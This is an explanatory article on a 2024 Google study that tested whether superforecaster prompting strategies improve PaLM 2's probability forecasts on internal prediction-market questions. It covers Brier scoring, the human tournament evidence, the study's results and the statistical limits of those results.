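# "Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?": the 2024 Google study of superforecaster prompts

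## Background: how forecasts are scored and what superforecasters do

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tested whether a language model (an AI system that is trained on text and answers written prompts) predicts events better when the prompt tells it to work like a superforecaster. Superforecasters are people whose probability forecasts were repeatedly among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. The test questions came from a prediction market inside Google, where employees trade on whether events will happen and the price serves as a probability. None of the five techniques borrowed from superforecasters beat a plain request for a probability. The researchers attributed the plain request's good score largely to the model's tendency to give low probabilities, because most of the events in the question set did not happen.

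### Scoring a probability forecast

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is not simply wrong if the day stays dry. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, most often with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of events, $f_t$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $t$, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible).

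| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 90% improves their score by 0.24 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.56 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcome, so 0.25 is the usual baseline for a forecaster with no information.

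The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but reports $f$. The score they should expect is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$$
$$= (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the forecast $f$, and the first is zero only when $f = p$, so reporting anything other than $p$ worsens the expected score. Some other plausible rules lack this property. If the score were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, a person who believes an event has a 60% chance would get the best expected score by saying 100%.

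The leftover term, $p(1-p)$, is large for toss-ups and small for events that are nearly certain either way, so some sets of questions are easier than others. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with other scores on the same questions. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more. On a set where one event in four happens, a person who answers 25% to every question scores about 0.19 without knowing anything about any particular event.

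The human tournaments used Brier's original version of the score, which adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, happening and not happening, and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question it is exactly double the score above, so tournament scores have to be halved before the two can be compared. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5 on the original version.

### The tournaments and the superforecasters

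From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, sponsored four yearly tournaments in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won each year by a wide margin. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the project's volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Volunteers could revise their answers until a question closed, and their score was an average over the days it was open.

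After each year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. The first group had 60 people in five teams of twelve. In the second year, they did better than every other group that Mellers and colleagues compared. For forecasts made in the last week of a question, they averaged 0.07 on the 0-to-2 scale, against 0.16 for ordinary teams.

If superforecasters had reached the top by luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that this did not happen in two successive years. Kokotajlo (2019), however, reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that some did fall back, and that roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next. Either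 way, superforecasters had real skill, but they also had better teammates and worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question where members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Because ability, teammates and effort all contributed to their lead, someone who copies one of their habits may get only a small part of it.

### The techniques

Pratt and colleagues drew their five techniques from this research and from *Superforecasting*, the popular book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner.

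The best-known strategy is to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, and then adjust for the case at hand. People tend to give the particulars of a case too much weight, and starting from a base rate makes them set those particulars aside at first. One tournament question, opened in September 2011, was about the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the rate for four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored a poor 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A sensible method can score badly on one question, so it takes a great many questions to tell whether it works.

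Breaking a question into parts is useful when several things must all go right. In Pratt and colleagues' example, a person who becomes US president must decide to run, win the party's nomination, win the election and stay healthy throughout. If each step has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happen, the chance of all four is about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is lower than many people would guess without breaking the question up.

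Arguing both sides means listing the reasons for and against an event even when one outcome looks nearly certain, because someone who argues only one side may overlook evidence for the other. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo in an interview that people on superforecaster forums commonly appoint a "red team" to argue against the apparent consensus.

When forecasts are scored by squared error, the average of several people's forecasts never scores worse than those people do on average. Suppose one person says 60% and another says 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625. The gain depends on how much the forecasts differ, so averaging doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake.

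Finally, superforecasters research the news, because a forecaster who missed a resignation last week would be working from older information than everyone else.

### How strong the human evidence is

The strongest evidence concerns training. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to a short course or no course, so a later difference in accuracy could reasonably be attributed to the course. The course took about an hour at most and covered topics including base rates, averaging, updating on new evidence and common biases. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) analysed all four years of the project and found that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% lower than untrained ones, depending on the year. In the second year, trained forecasters averaged 0.34 and untrained ones 0.39 on the 0-to-2 scale.

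That gain is modest, but striking for an hour's reading. However, Chang and colleagues kept only people who had answered more than 30 questions in the year, so the groups they compared were not exactly the ones created by random assignment.

The experiment tested techniques in bundles, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to borrow just one. In the first year, one course taught probability, including base rates and averaging, while a rival course taught people to imagine different futures and question their assumptions. Chang and colleagues found that the two did about equally well, with gains of 10% and 11%. Mellers and colleagues, using a larger group from the same year, found the probability course somewhat better. Neither analysis isolated the effect of base rates or any other single technique.

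The evidence for individual techniques is mostly correlational. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Their average score was 0.17 when they ticked "comparison classes", the course's name for base rates, which was much better than the 0.37 when they ticked nothing. But people may use base rates mainly on questions that have an obvious one, and those questions may be easier. Such correlations can be misleading. Forecasts tagged "post-mortem analysis" scored terribly, at 1.04, probably because people conduct post-mortems after getting something wrong. Forecasts tagged "other perspectives", the principle closest to arguing both sides, also had worse scores.

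The evidence for teamwork is stronger. The project also assigned people to teams at random, and team members forecast more accurately than people who worked alone. But members shared both news articles and arguments, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from research and how much from discussion. Within teams, people who commented more tended to be slightly more accurate (the correlations with error were −0.19 and −0.22). Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that the best single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often a person updated a forecast. This is also a correlation, and keen or able people may simply update more.

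Mellers and colleagues cite promising laboratory studies from 1978 and 1980 on breaking questions down and considering contrary evidence, but the tournaments did not test either technique by itself. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* therefore overstates the evidence by presenting the book's ten pieces of advice as behaviours "experimentally demonstrated" to boost accuracy. The experiments support training and teamwork, but not each piece of advice separately, so a test of the separate pieces on a language model had no similar human result for comparison.

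### Language models as forecasters by mid-2024

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a public tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that ran from July to October 2023. Their prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster with a strong record, and asked it to weigh reasons for and against, use base rates and consider different perspectives. Pratt and colleagues later reused this text. On the 23 yes-or-no questions GPT-4 scored 0.20, while the median forecast of the human crowd, recorded on the same day, scored 0.07. (These scores and those below are on the 0-to-1 scale.)

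GPT-4's score was not statistically distinguishable from the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. With only 23 questions, this is weak evidence that the model had no forecasting skill, but the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd was too large to attribute to chance. Schoenegger and Park did not run a plain prompt for comparison, so their result doesn't show whether the superforecaster wording helped, hurt or had no effect.

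Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, used a much larger test set of 914 questions from five forecasting platforms. They first tested 14 models without access to news. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, and most did about as badly as random guessing or worse. The human crowd scored 0.149.

They then built a scaffold, a program around the model that runs searches, chains prompts and combines several answers. It worked in steps:

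- The model split each question into sub-questions and wrote search queries, and the program fetched news articles, discarded irrelevant ones and passed on summaries of the rest.
- A prompt asked the model to restate the question, argue for and against, weigh the arguments, and check its answer for overconfidence and against base rates.
- A second copy of GPT-4 had extra training on written reasoning from older questions, limited to cases where the resulting forecast had beaten the crowd.
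- The program took three forecasts from each of the two models and averaged them, discounting outliers.

The full system scored 0.179, about halfway between the best plain model and the crowd. Halawi and colleagues then tested it with parts removed. Without the extra training, the score worsened to 0.186. Without the news as well, it worsened to 0.206, almost exactly plain GPT-4's score. News therefore made most of the difference, and the reasoning prompt, which they had picked from 15 candidates and which contained several superforecaster techniques, had achieved almost no improvement on its own.

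Their simpler comparison of prompts supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Asking for structured reasoning barely changed GPT-4's score (0.208 and 0.209), improved that of Google's Gemini-Pro (0.243 to 0.230) and worsened that of Meta's Llama-2-13B (0.226 to 0.268). The full system also had a different bias from the one Pratt and colleagues would report. It rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the crowd was rightly confident that an event would not happen.

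### Why the events must come after the training cutoff

A fair test of a language model's forecasting uses events that were unresolved at the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, and have resolved since. If an event resolved before the cutoff, the answer may be in the training data, so asking a current model who will win the 2012 US presidential election tests its memory. A forecast of the 2052 election can't be scored until the election takes place.

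Schoenegger and Park met this condition in the cleanest way, by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, but that takes months. The alternative is to forecast past events as if from an earlier date, which can leak information in less obvious ways. Halawi and colleagues had to choose the dates on which their system would "forecast" each question. They based these dates on the question's official closing day, because spacing them evenly up to the day it resolved could have revealed the answer. A question like "Will this happen by December?" resolves early only if the event happens, so a schedule that ended in August would have shown that it had.

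Comparisons with people need the same care, because a crowd that has read three more months of news than the model has an advantage unrelated to skill. The model has that advantage if its training data is more recent than the crowd's forecasts. Pratt and colleagues therefore used both sets of forecasts as of a single day just after the model's cutoff.

All this assumes that the model's training cutoff is known, but developers often do not publish it. Asking the model is unreliable. In November 2023 ChatGPT gave its cutoff as September 2021, then correctly answered a question about 2022 in a new conversation. Pratt and colleagues also needed a cutoff early enough that hundreds of later events had resolved, which ruled out the newest models. They chose Google's PaLM 2, whose training data ended in July 2022, a date they had to get from one of its engineers by private correspondence.

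## The experiment: five strategies against a plain prompt

### The questions and the human crowd

Pratt and colleagues took their questions from GleanGen, Google's internal prediction market. Employees launched it in 2020, when the pandemic had made planning difficult. Schwarz and Taylor (2021) report in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* that it had gathered over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 people by December 2021. Dan Schwarz, the engineer who set it up, writes in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) that he filled it with entertaining questions to attract users, as Google had done with an earlier market in 2005. Traders compete for play money and a place on a leaderboard. According to *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on forecasting, any employee can write a question, and moderators amend questions whose outcomes would be hard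 to judge.

Much of GleanGen concerns confidential Google matters. Pratt and colleagues removed five company-internal categories and kept four: the technology industry, finance, Covid-19 and a miscellaneous group. They report over 2,000 traders, well below Schwarz and Taylor's figure, perhaps because they counted only people who traded on the questions they used. They split the remaining events into a validation set, normally used while developing a method, and a test set, normally kept for a final check.

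| Set | Events | Happened | Did not happen | Median trades per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 351 | 140 | 211 | 112 |
| Test | 341 | 118 | 223 | 100 |

The number of trades per validation event ranged from two to 2,815, so on some questions the crowd was only a couple of people.

Google does not appear to have released the data. Its web page for Pratt and colleagues' study has only the abstract, and the paper includes only a few example events. Outsiders therefore can't test a newer model on the same questions or check whether a few unusual questions drove the results.

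### How a market price became the human forecast

On GleanGen, a trader can either click to say that the current consensus is too high or too low, or enter a range of probabilities and a level of confidence. The software turns these predictions into offers to buy and sell, with the probability as the price and the confidence as the quantity, and matches buyers with sellers. Pratt and colleagues used the midpoint between the highest remaining offer to buy and the lowest remaining offer to sell as the human forecast. If those offers were 20% and 30%, the human forecast would be 25%.

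The crowd was decent but not a panel of superforecasters. Schwarz and Taylor charted the market's prices on its first 200 probability questions against what happened, and judged the market fairly accurate. Astral Codex Ten saw an error in the same chart that traders using real money would probably have removed. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that prices in Google's earlier market were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's stock was rising. Dropping the company-internal questions may have reduced that bias in the 2024 study.

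### One model and one forecast date

Pratt and colleagues dated every forecast 1 August 2022, just after PaLM 2's reported July cutoff. This kept the comparison with the market simple but excluded most of their data. Only 78 of the 351 validation events were open for trading that day, so the validation scores appear to be based on those alone.

The cutoff is uncertain because Google's public documents give other dates. Google's *PaLM 2 models*, a page for developers, gives mid-2021. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noticed that Google Cloud's documentation listed a cutoff of February 2023 for the larger PaLM 2 models. Those documents describe versions offered to outside developers, and the study may have used a different one. Models also often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that locates cutoffs by asking models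 about past news.

If PaLM 2's knowledge stopped in mid-2021, the traders had a year more news than the model. If its knowledge extended to February 2023, some of the answers could have been in the training data, which would be a worse problem. Either problem would distort the comparison with people more than the comparison between prompts, because the same model answered every prompt.

### What each prompt asked for

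The Basic prompt gives the event's name, the exact condition for it to count, the deadline, the current date, the number of days left and a short description. It ends with an unfinished line for the model to complete with a probability between 0% and 100%.

The Forecaster prompt puts Schoenegger and Park's superforecaster paragraph before the same text. Pratt and colleagues copied the whole paragraph, including an instruction about forecasting continuous quantities that doesn't apply to yes-or-no events. The paragraph also includes an instruction to outline reasons, but the prompt still ends with the request for a number.

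Each of the five strategies uses a chain of prompts, and the program inserts the model's answer to one prompt into the next. The Base Rates chain is the easiest to follow. Suppose the event is that the chief executive of Northway, an invented airline, leaves by 31 December 2022.

1. The first prompt asks the model for a question about how often similar events happen, and gives three examples. The model might write, "How often does the head of a large airline leave in a given year?"
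2. The second prompt asks the model to answer that question in a complete sentence. It has no search tool, so it answers from memory, perhaps, "About 15% of airline chief executives leave each year."
3. The third prompt contains the superforecaster paragraph, the details of the event and that sentence, and asks for a probability.

Because 1 August to 31 December is only 152 days, a careful human forecaster would scale the yearly 15% down to about 6% before considering anything particular to Northway. The third prompt labels the sentence as a base rate but gives no instructions for using it. The examples in the first prompt are not ideal either. One is a question about how many times in the past 100 years a member of the US House of Representatives has stepped down early, which gives a count but no probability for any one member. Another is about a company's profits in each of the last five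 years, which are useful background but not a frequency. If the model recalls the wrong rate in the second step, no later step corrects it.

**Both Sides** starts with two separate prompts, one asking for a paragraph of evidence that the event will happen and the other for a paragraph of evidence that it won't. Each prompt also tells the model to use base rates. The final prompt gives the superforecaster paragraph, followed by the two evidence paragraphs, and asks for a probability, so this strategy tests two techniques in combination.

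**Breakdown**, which the appendix calls "Sequences", asks the model to list sequences of events that would lead to the outcome. For Northway, profits might fall, the board might lose patience and the chief executive might then resign. A second prompt rewrites the event as its opposite, and a third asks for sequences that would lead to that opposite. The final prompt shows the model both lists and asks it to discuss them and give a probability.

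This falls short of the full technique because the model is never prompted for the probability of a step, so it has no probabilities to multiply. Some of the worked examples have only one step. For a human setting foot on Mars by 2030, the sample "sequences" are that SpaceX, NASA or another country lands someone there. The strategy's results are therefore weak evidence about the way superforecasters break a question into parts.

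**Crowd** first asks the model which expert it would consult, then tells it to answer as that expert. In that role, the model discusses its expertise and the details of the event, and gives the probabilities that the event will ever happen and that it will happen by the deadline. Pratt and colleagues describe the strategy as averaging the forecasts of several such personas. It is the only one of the five strategies whose prompts omit the superforecaster paragraph.

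**News API** first asks the model for a few search terms, which for Northway might be the airline's name and "chief executive". The program uses them to search *The New York Times* and Hacker News, a site where users share mostly technology stories. Further prompts have the model discard irrelevant headlines and paraphrase the remaining ones from the *Times*. The last prompt combines the headlines with the superforecaster paragraph and the details of the event, and asks for an explanation and a probability.

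### Eight nearly identical answers

For each method, the program collected eight predictions and averaged them, using a second language model to extract the number from each answer. Pratt and colleagues hoped averaging would make the forecasts less sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt.

Generating eight answers can't have made much difference, because the study used a temperature of 0.01. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature $T$, a model picks each possible next word with a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the word's original probability. With $T = 0.01$ the exponent is 100, so a word that was originally 10% more likely than its rival becomes about 14,000 times as likely ($1.1^{100}$). Unless two options were almost exactly tied, the eight answers would be nearly the same.

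This matters most for Crowd. If the same setting applied when the model chose an expert, the model would usually have picked the same one each time, leaving almost no differences to average out.

### The scores

These are the Brier scores on both sets, where lower is better:

| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Human (market) | 0.1334 | 0.1413 |
| Basic | 0.1221 | 0.1062 |
| Forecaster | 0.1483 | 0.1206 |
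| Breakdown | 0.1895 | 0.1815 |
| Base Rates | 0.1562 | 0.1233 |
| Both Sides | 0.1553 | 0.1437 |
| Crowd | 0.1706 | 0.1611 |
| News API | 0.1235 | 0.1138 |

Basic came first on both sets and News API second, with Forecaster the next best of the prompts. Crowd and Breakdown came last both times. Among the prompts, only Base Rates and Both Sides swapped places. This consistency is reassuring because a ranking from one set could easily have been a fluke.

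Basic also beat the market on both sets. This surprised Pratt and colleagues, who had expected a prediction market to be hard to beat. They attributed the result to PaLM 2's tendency to give low probabilities. Forecaster and Base Rates lost to the market on the validation set but beat it on the test set.

The tables give no margins of error, and some of the gaps are tiny. On the validation set, Basic led News API by 0.0014. If that score rests on 78 events, raising the forecast for a single event that did happen from 30% to 39% would have closed the gap. The lead was larger on the test set, at 0.0076, but these two numbers are weak evidence that news made the forecasts worse. Breakdown trailed Basic by much more, about 0.07 on both sets.

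### The paragraph that four strategies share

Pratt and colleagues compare every strategy with Basic. This puts Breakdown, Base Rates, Both Sides and News API at a disadvantage, because all four contain the superforecaster paragraph. Adding that paragraph alone to Basic made the forecasts worse, raising the Brier score by 0.0262 on the validation set and 0.0144 on the test set.

To see what a strategy's own steps contributed, the better comparison is with Forecaster, which has the paragraph but not the steps. In this table a minus sign means that the strategy improved on Forecaster:

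| Strategy | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | +0.0412 | +0.0609 |
| Base Rates | +0.0079 | +0.0027 |
| Both Sides | +0.0070 | +0.0231 |
| News API | −0.0248 | −0.0068 |

News API improved on this baseline, cutting the score by about 17% on the validation set and 6% on the test set. This fits Halawi and colleagues' finding that news accounted for most of their system's improvement. Base Rates did slightly worse than Forecaster, but the differences were small enough to be noise. It also did worse than Basic, but the shared paragraph accounted for more than three quarters of that gap. Breakdown still seems to make forecasts worse, and Both Sides seems to do so on only one of the two sets.

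The paragraph causes a second difficulty because it already tells the model to consider base rates and to weigh reasons for and against, so Forecaster already includes those techniques. When Base Rates fails to beat Forecaster, this suggests that a separate base-rate step adds little to a prompt that already mentions base rates. It doesn't show how adding only base rates would affect a plain prompt. The human tournaments had a similar problem, since their training courses also taught techniques in bundles.

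Forecaster is also an imperfect baseline for two of the four strategies. The final prompts of Base Rates and Both Sides end with the same line as Forecaster, so they differ from it only in the material their earlier steps supplied. But Breakdown and News API end with an explicit request to explain the forecast, which could itself change the answer. Crowd has no matched baseline. A fair one would ask a single expert for a forecast in the same format, to show whether averaging several experts' forecasts helped.

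Another caveat about the improvement from news is that the paper states no date limit on the headline searches. The queries in the appendix contain only search terms, and no prompt includes an instruction to ignore headlines from after 1 August 2022. One prompt even includes a made-up sample headline dated 1 January 2023. The searches may have had a limit that the paper doesn't mention. Without one, a search for Northway could have returned a report that its chief executive had resigned in October, which would have given the model the answer.

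*Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* describes one of the stricter tests of forecasting with news developed since, Bench to the Future (2025), which gives a model web pages saved when each question was written, so it can't see later information. Any leak in Pratt and colleagues' experiment was probably limited, because a model that could often read the outcome should have beaten Basic easily. But even a few leaked outcomes could account for the small gain on the test set.

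The study omitted an obvious test, the Basic prompt with headlines but no superforecaster paragraph. On the validation set, the paragraph worsened the score by 0.0262 and the news steps improved it by 0.0248. If headlines had helped the Basic prompt anywhere near as much, it would have had the best score in the study.

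## Why the plain prompt scored best: the authors' tests and their limits

Pratt and colleagues doubted that the Basic prompt's good score reflected forecasting skill. They proposed that PaLM 2 tends to give low probabilities when prompted only for a number, which improves its score when most events don't happen. They expect most forecasting datasets to have the same imbalance, because questions must set precise, checkable conditions, and few events meet them. If they are right, the strategies scored worse because they raised the model's forecasts, not because they made it worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

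### Three tests of the hypothesis

The first test used a new measure, the Weighted Brier Score. It is the average of two Brier scores, one for the events that happened and one for the events that did not, so each group counts equally however many events it contains. These are the results on the validation set, where lower is better:

| Method | Events that happened | Events that did not | Weighted Brier Score |
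|---|---|---|---|
| Human (market) | 0.2592 | 0.0901 | 0.1746 |
| Basic | 0.3407 | 0.0503 | 0.1955 |
| Forecaster | 0.3334 | 0.0860 | 0.2097 |
| Breakdown | 0.2378 | 0.1728 | 0.2053 |
| Base Rates | 0.4545 | 0.0534 | 0.2540 |
| Both Sides | 0.3406 | 0.0914 | 0.2159 |
| Crowd | 0.2176 | 0.1544 | 0.1860 |
| News API | 0.3353 | 0.0546 | 0.1950 |

On this measure the market comes first and Basic falls to fourth, behind Crowd and News API, so the finding that no strategy beat the plain prompt holds only for the ordinary Brier score. Every method did worse on events that happened than on events that didn't, but the difference was larger for Basic than for the market. Pratt and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis.

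For the second test, Pratt and colleagues collected two forecasts for each event, one from the Basic prompt and one from a version that asked for a rationale before the answer. The forecasts with a rationale were consistently higher. The researchers concluded that strategies hurt accuracy by raising probabilities. But they plotted these forecasts without scoring them, so the test shows only that asking for a rationale raises the probabilities.

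In the third test, the authors reworded every event as its opposite, changing "Candidate A becomes president" to "Candidate A does not become president". The two probabilities should add up to 1. PaLM 2 gave the original events 25% on average and their opposites 60%, a total of about 0.86. Subtracting each forecast for an opposite from 1 gives a second forecast for the original event. These second forecasts averaged 40% and had a Brier score of 0.1814, far worse than Basic's 0.1221.

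This is the best evidence that the model leans towards low probabilities, although awkward wording could explain part of the result. In the Basic prompt, the event "must happen" within a set number of days, which is an odd way to describe a candidate not becoming president. If the reworded events went into the same template, the model may have misread some of them.

### Basic's forecasts were about right on average

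Pratt and colleagues do not report how many of the 78 events happened, but their scores imply the number. If a fraction $q$ happened, the overall Brier score is $q$ times the score on those events plus $1-q$ times the score on the rest. For the market, this gives

$$q = \frac{0.1334 - 0.0901}{0.2592 - 0.0901} \approx 0.256$$

which is 20 events out of 78. The other methods' scores give fractions between 0.245 and 0.257. In the full validation set, 40% of events happened, so the events open on 1 August 2022 were an unusually negative group.

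The Basic prompt's forecasts averaged 25.3%, almost exactly the share of events that happened. The market's forecasts averaged 32.8%, about 7 percentage points too high. Any lean PaLM 2 had did not make Basic's forecasts too low overall on these events.

Low forecasts alone can't produce a score of 0.1221 either. A forecaster who said 10% every time would have scored about 0.215, and one who knew the overall rate and always said 26% would have scored 0.191. Basic did 36% better than that, so it must have given higher probabilities to the events that happened. In the published scores, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome on those events was 0.3407, so the average gap was at most $\sqrt{0.3407}$, or 0.58. Basic therefore gave them at least 42% on average. Its overall average was 25.3%, so it must have given the events that didn't happen no more than 20% on average.

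The market's forecasts were too high by 0.072 on average, which explains some of its loss to Basic. A Brier score equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so this overestimate added about 0.005 to the market's score. Lowering every market forecast by 0.072 would have closed just under half of the 0.0113 gap. By the same calculation, the higher average forecast for the reworded events explains only a third of their extra error. The rest came from errors that varied from event to event.

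The lean could still be real. Averaging PaLM 2's forecasts from the two wordings gives 32.5%, which is close to the market's average and also too high. The low numbers from the Basic prompt may have cancelled out a tendency to overestimate, which would be luck that might not last. If both forecasters kept the same scores on each type of event, the market would overtake Basic once more than 33% of events happened. Pratt and colleagues were right to be wary of assuming that Basic would beat a market elsewhere, even though its score reflected some skill.

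### The strategies did not all raise the forecasts

Breakdown and Crowd fit the hypothesis well. Both did much better than Basic on events that happened and much worse on events that did not, as expected if their forecasts were higher for both kinds of event. Their final prompts also have the model explain its rationale, which raised the forecasts in the second test.

The Base Rates prompt scored slightly worse than Basic on events that did not happen (0.0534 against 0.0503) and much worse on events that did (0.4545 against 0.3407). Higher forecasts do not explain this result, because they should have improved the score on events that happened. The model may instead have recalled low base rates for unusual events and then given too little weight to evidence that a particular one was coming.

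The other results are mixed. Both Sides lost accuracy on events that did not happen and gained almost none on events that did, so a general rise in its forecasts does not explain this well. News API closely matched Basic on both groups, even though its last prompt includes a request for an explanation. The headlines may have offset the effect of writing one. Pratt and colleagues did not publish the average forecast for any strategy. Those averages would have settled much of this directly.

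### Why the Weighted Brier Score misleads

Even a perfect forecaster looks biased if you sort their forecasts by outcome. Imagine 100 events, of which 80 have a 10% chance and 20 have a 90% chance. On average 26 will happen, 8 from the first group and 18 from the second. A forecaster who reports the true chances will score 0.256 on the events that happened and 0.032 on the rest. That gap looks like a lean towards low probabilities, even though every forecast matched the true chance.

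Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of groceries that sold no units on a given day. Every forecast for them was too high, because nobody predicts negative sales. He recommends grouping by forecast rather than by outcome, such as by checking whether about 10% of the events with forecasts near 10% happened. Pratt and colleagues did not publish this check.

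The Weighted Brier Score also rewards forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. Suppose an event has a true probability $p$ and the forecaster reports $f$. Because the score divides each group's errors by the size of that group, the expected penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{p}{q}(1-f)^2 + \frac{1-p}{1-q}f^2$$

where $q$ is again the share of all events that happen. Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives the best report:

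$$f^* = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

The best report equals $p$ only when half of all events happen, or when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. With $q = 0.26$ and $p = 0.10$, the best report is $0.074/(0.074+0.234)$, or about 24%. For an event with a 26% chance, it is 50%. The Weighted Brier Score is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

In the example of 100 events, exaggerating improves the weighted score while making the ordinary one worse:

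| Forecasts for the two groups | Weighted Brier Score | Ordinary Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% (the true chances) | 0.144 | 0.090 |
| 24% and 96% | 0.130 | 0.106 |

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) discusses a general result that includes this formula as a special case. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, and forecasters then get the best expected score by reporting the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled. The paper also simulates a forecaster who always adds 2.5 to the best available prediction. Over all cases, this forecaster's average squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the best forecast. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the biased forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

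The weighted measure favours higher forecasts, so the market's first place and Crowd's second are weak evidence that they forecast well, and the measure can't show that Basic's forecasts were too low. Splitting the results by outcome is still useful for comparing two methods on the same events. If one method does worse both on events that happened and on events that didn't, as Base Rates did against Basic, it will do worse overall whatever weight each group gets. If each method does better on one group, as with Basic and the market, the overall winner depends on how many of the events happen.

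### What 78 events can and cannot reveal

Pratt and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Computing them would require the forecasts for individual events, but a figure from a later study allows a rough estimate. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how much the score difference between two prompts varies from question to question. For their two main base-rate prompts, the standard deviation was about 0.11.

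If the same figure applies to PaLM 2, the smallest true gap that 78 events would have an 80% chance of detecting is

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \frac{0.11}{\sqrt{78}} \approx 0.035$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. On the validation set, only Breakdown and Crowd trailed Basic by more than the minimum detectable difference, with gaps of 0.067 and 0.049. Base Rates (0.034) and Both Sides (0.033) fell just short of it, and Forecaster (0.026) fell further short. News API's gap of 0.001 and Basic's lead of 0.011 over the market were far below it.

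An observed gap needs to exceed only about 0.024 to be statistically significant, so the results for Base Rates, Both Sides and Forecaster might just qualify. But this threshold depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.17 across the later study's prompts. At 0.17 the threshold rises to 0.038, and only Breakdown and Crowd exceed it. It would be higher still if some events were related, such as several that depend on the same fall in technology shares. Every strategy also scored worse than Basic on the test set, which is some further evidence that the gaps are real.

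The study was too small to detect modest benefits reliably. Detecting a Brier score gap of 0.01 would take about 950 events. In the first year of the human tournaments, short training courses improved Brier scores by about 10%. The same improvement over the Basic prompt would be a gap of 0.012, which would take about 640 events to detect reliably. This experiment would therefore probably have missed a strategy that helped PaLM 2 as much as training helped people.

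### Do other models lean the same way?

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) found a lean in the opposite direction, towards "yes". The researchers asked 12 language models to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The median of the models' forecasts scored 0.20 and the human crowd scored 0.19, a difference well within chance. The 1,007 individual forecasts gave "yes" an average probability of 57%, but only 14 of the questions (45%) resolved that way. The researchers compared this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content.

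The authors report a *t* statistic of 86.20 for the difference between the average forecast and 50%, but they got that value by comparing 57.35 with 0.5 instead of 50. The correct value is about 11, which still puts the average clearly above 50%. It is less certain that the average was too high, because that depends on just 31 outcomes. If every question had a 57% chance of resolving "yes", 14 or fewer would still have done so more than one time in ten.

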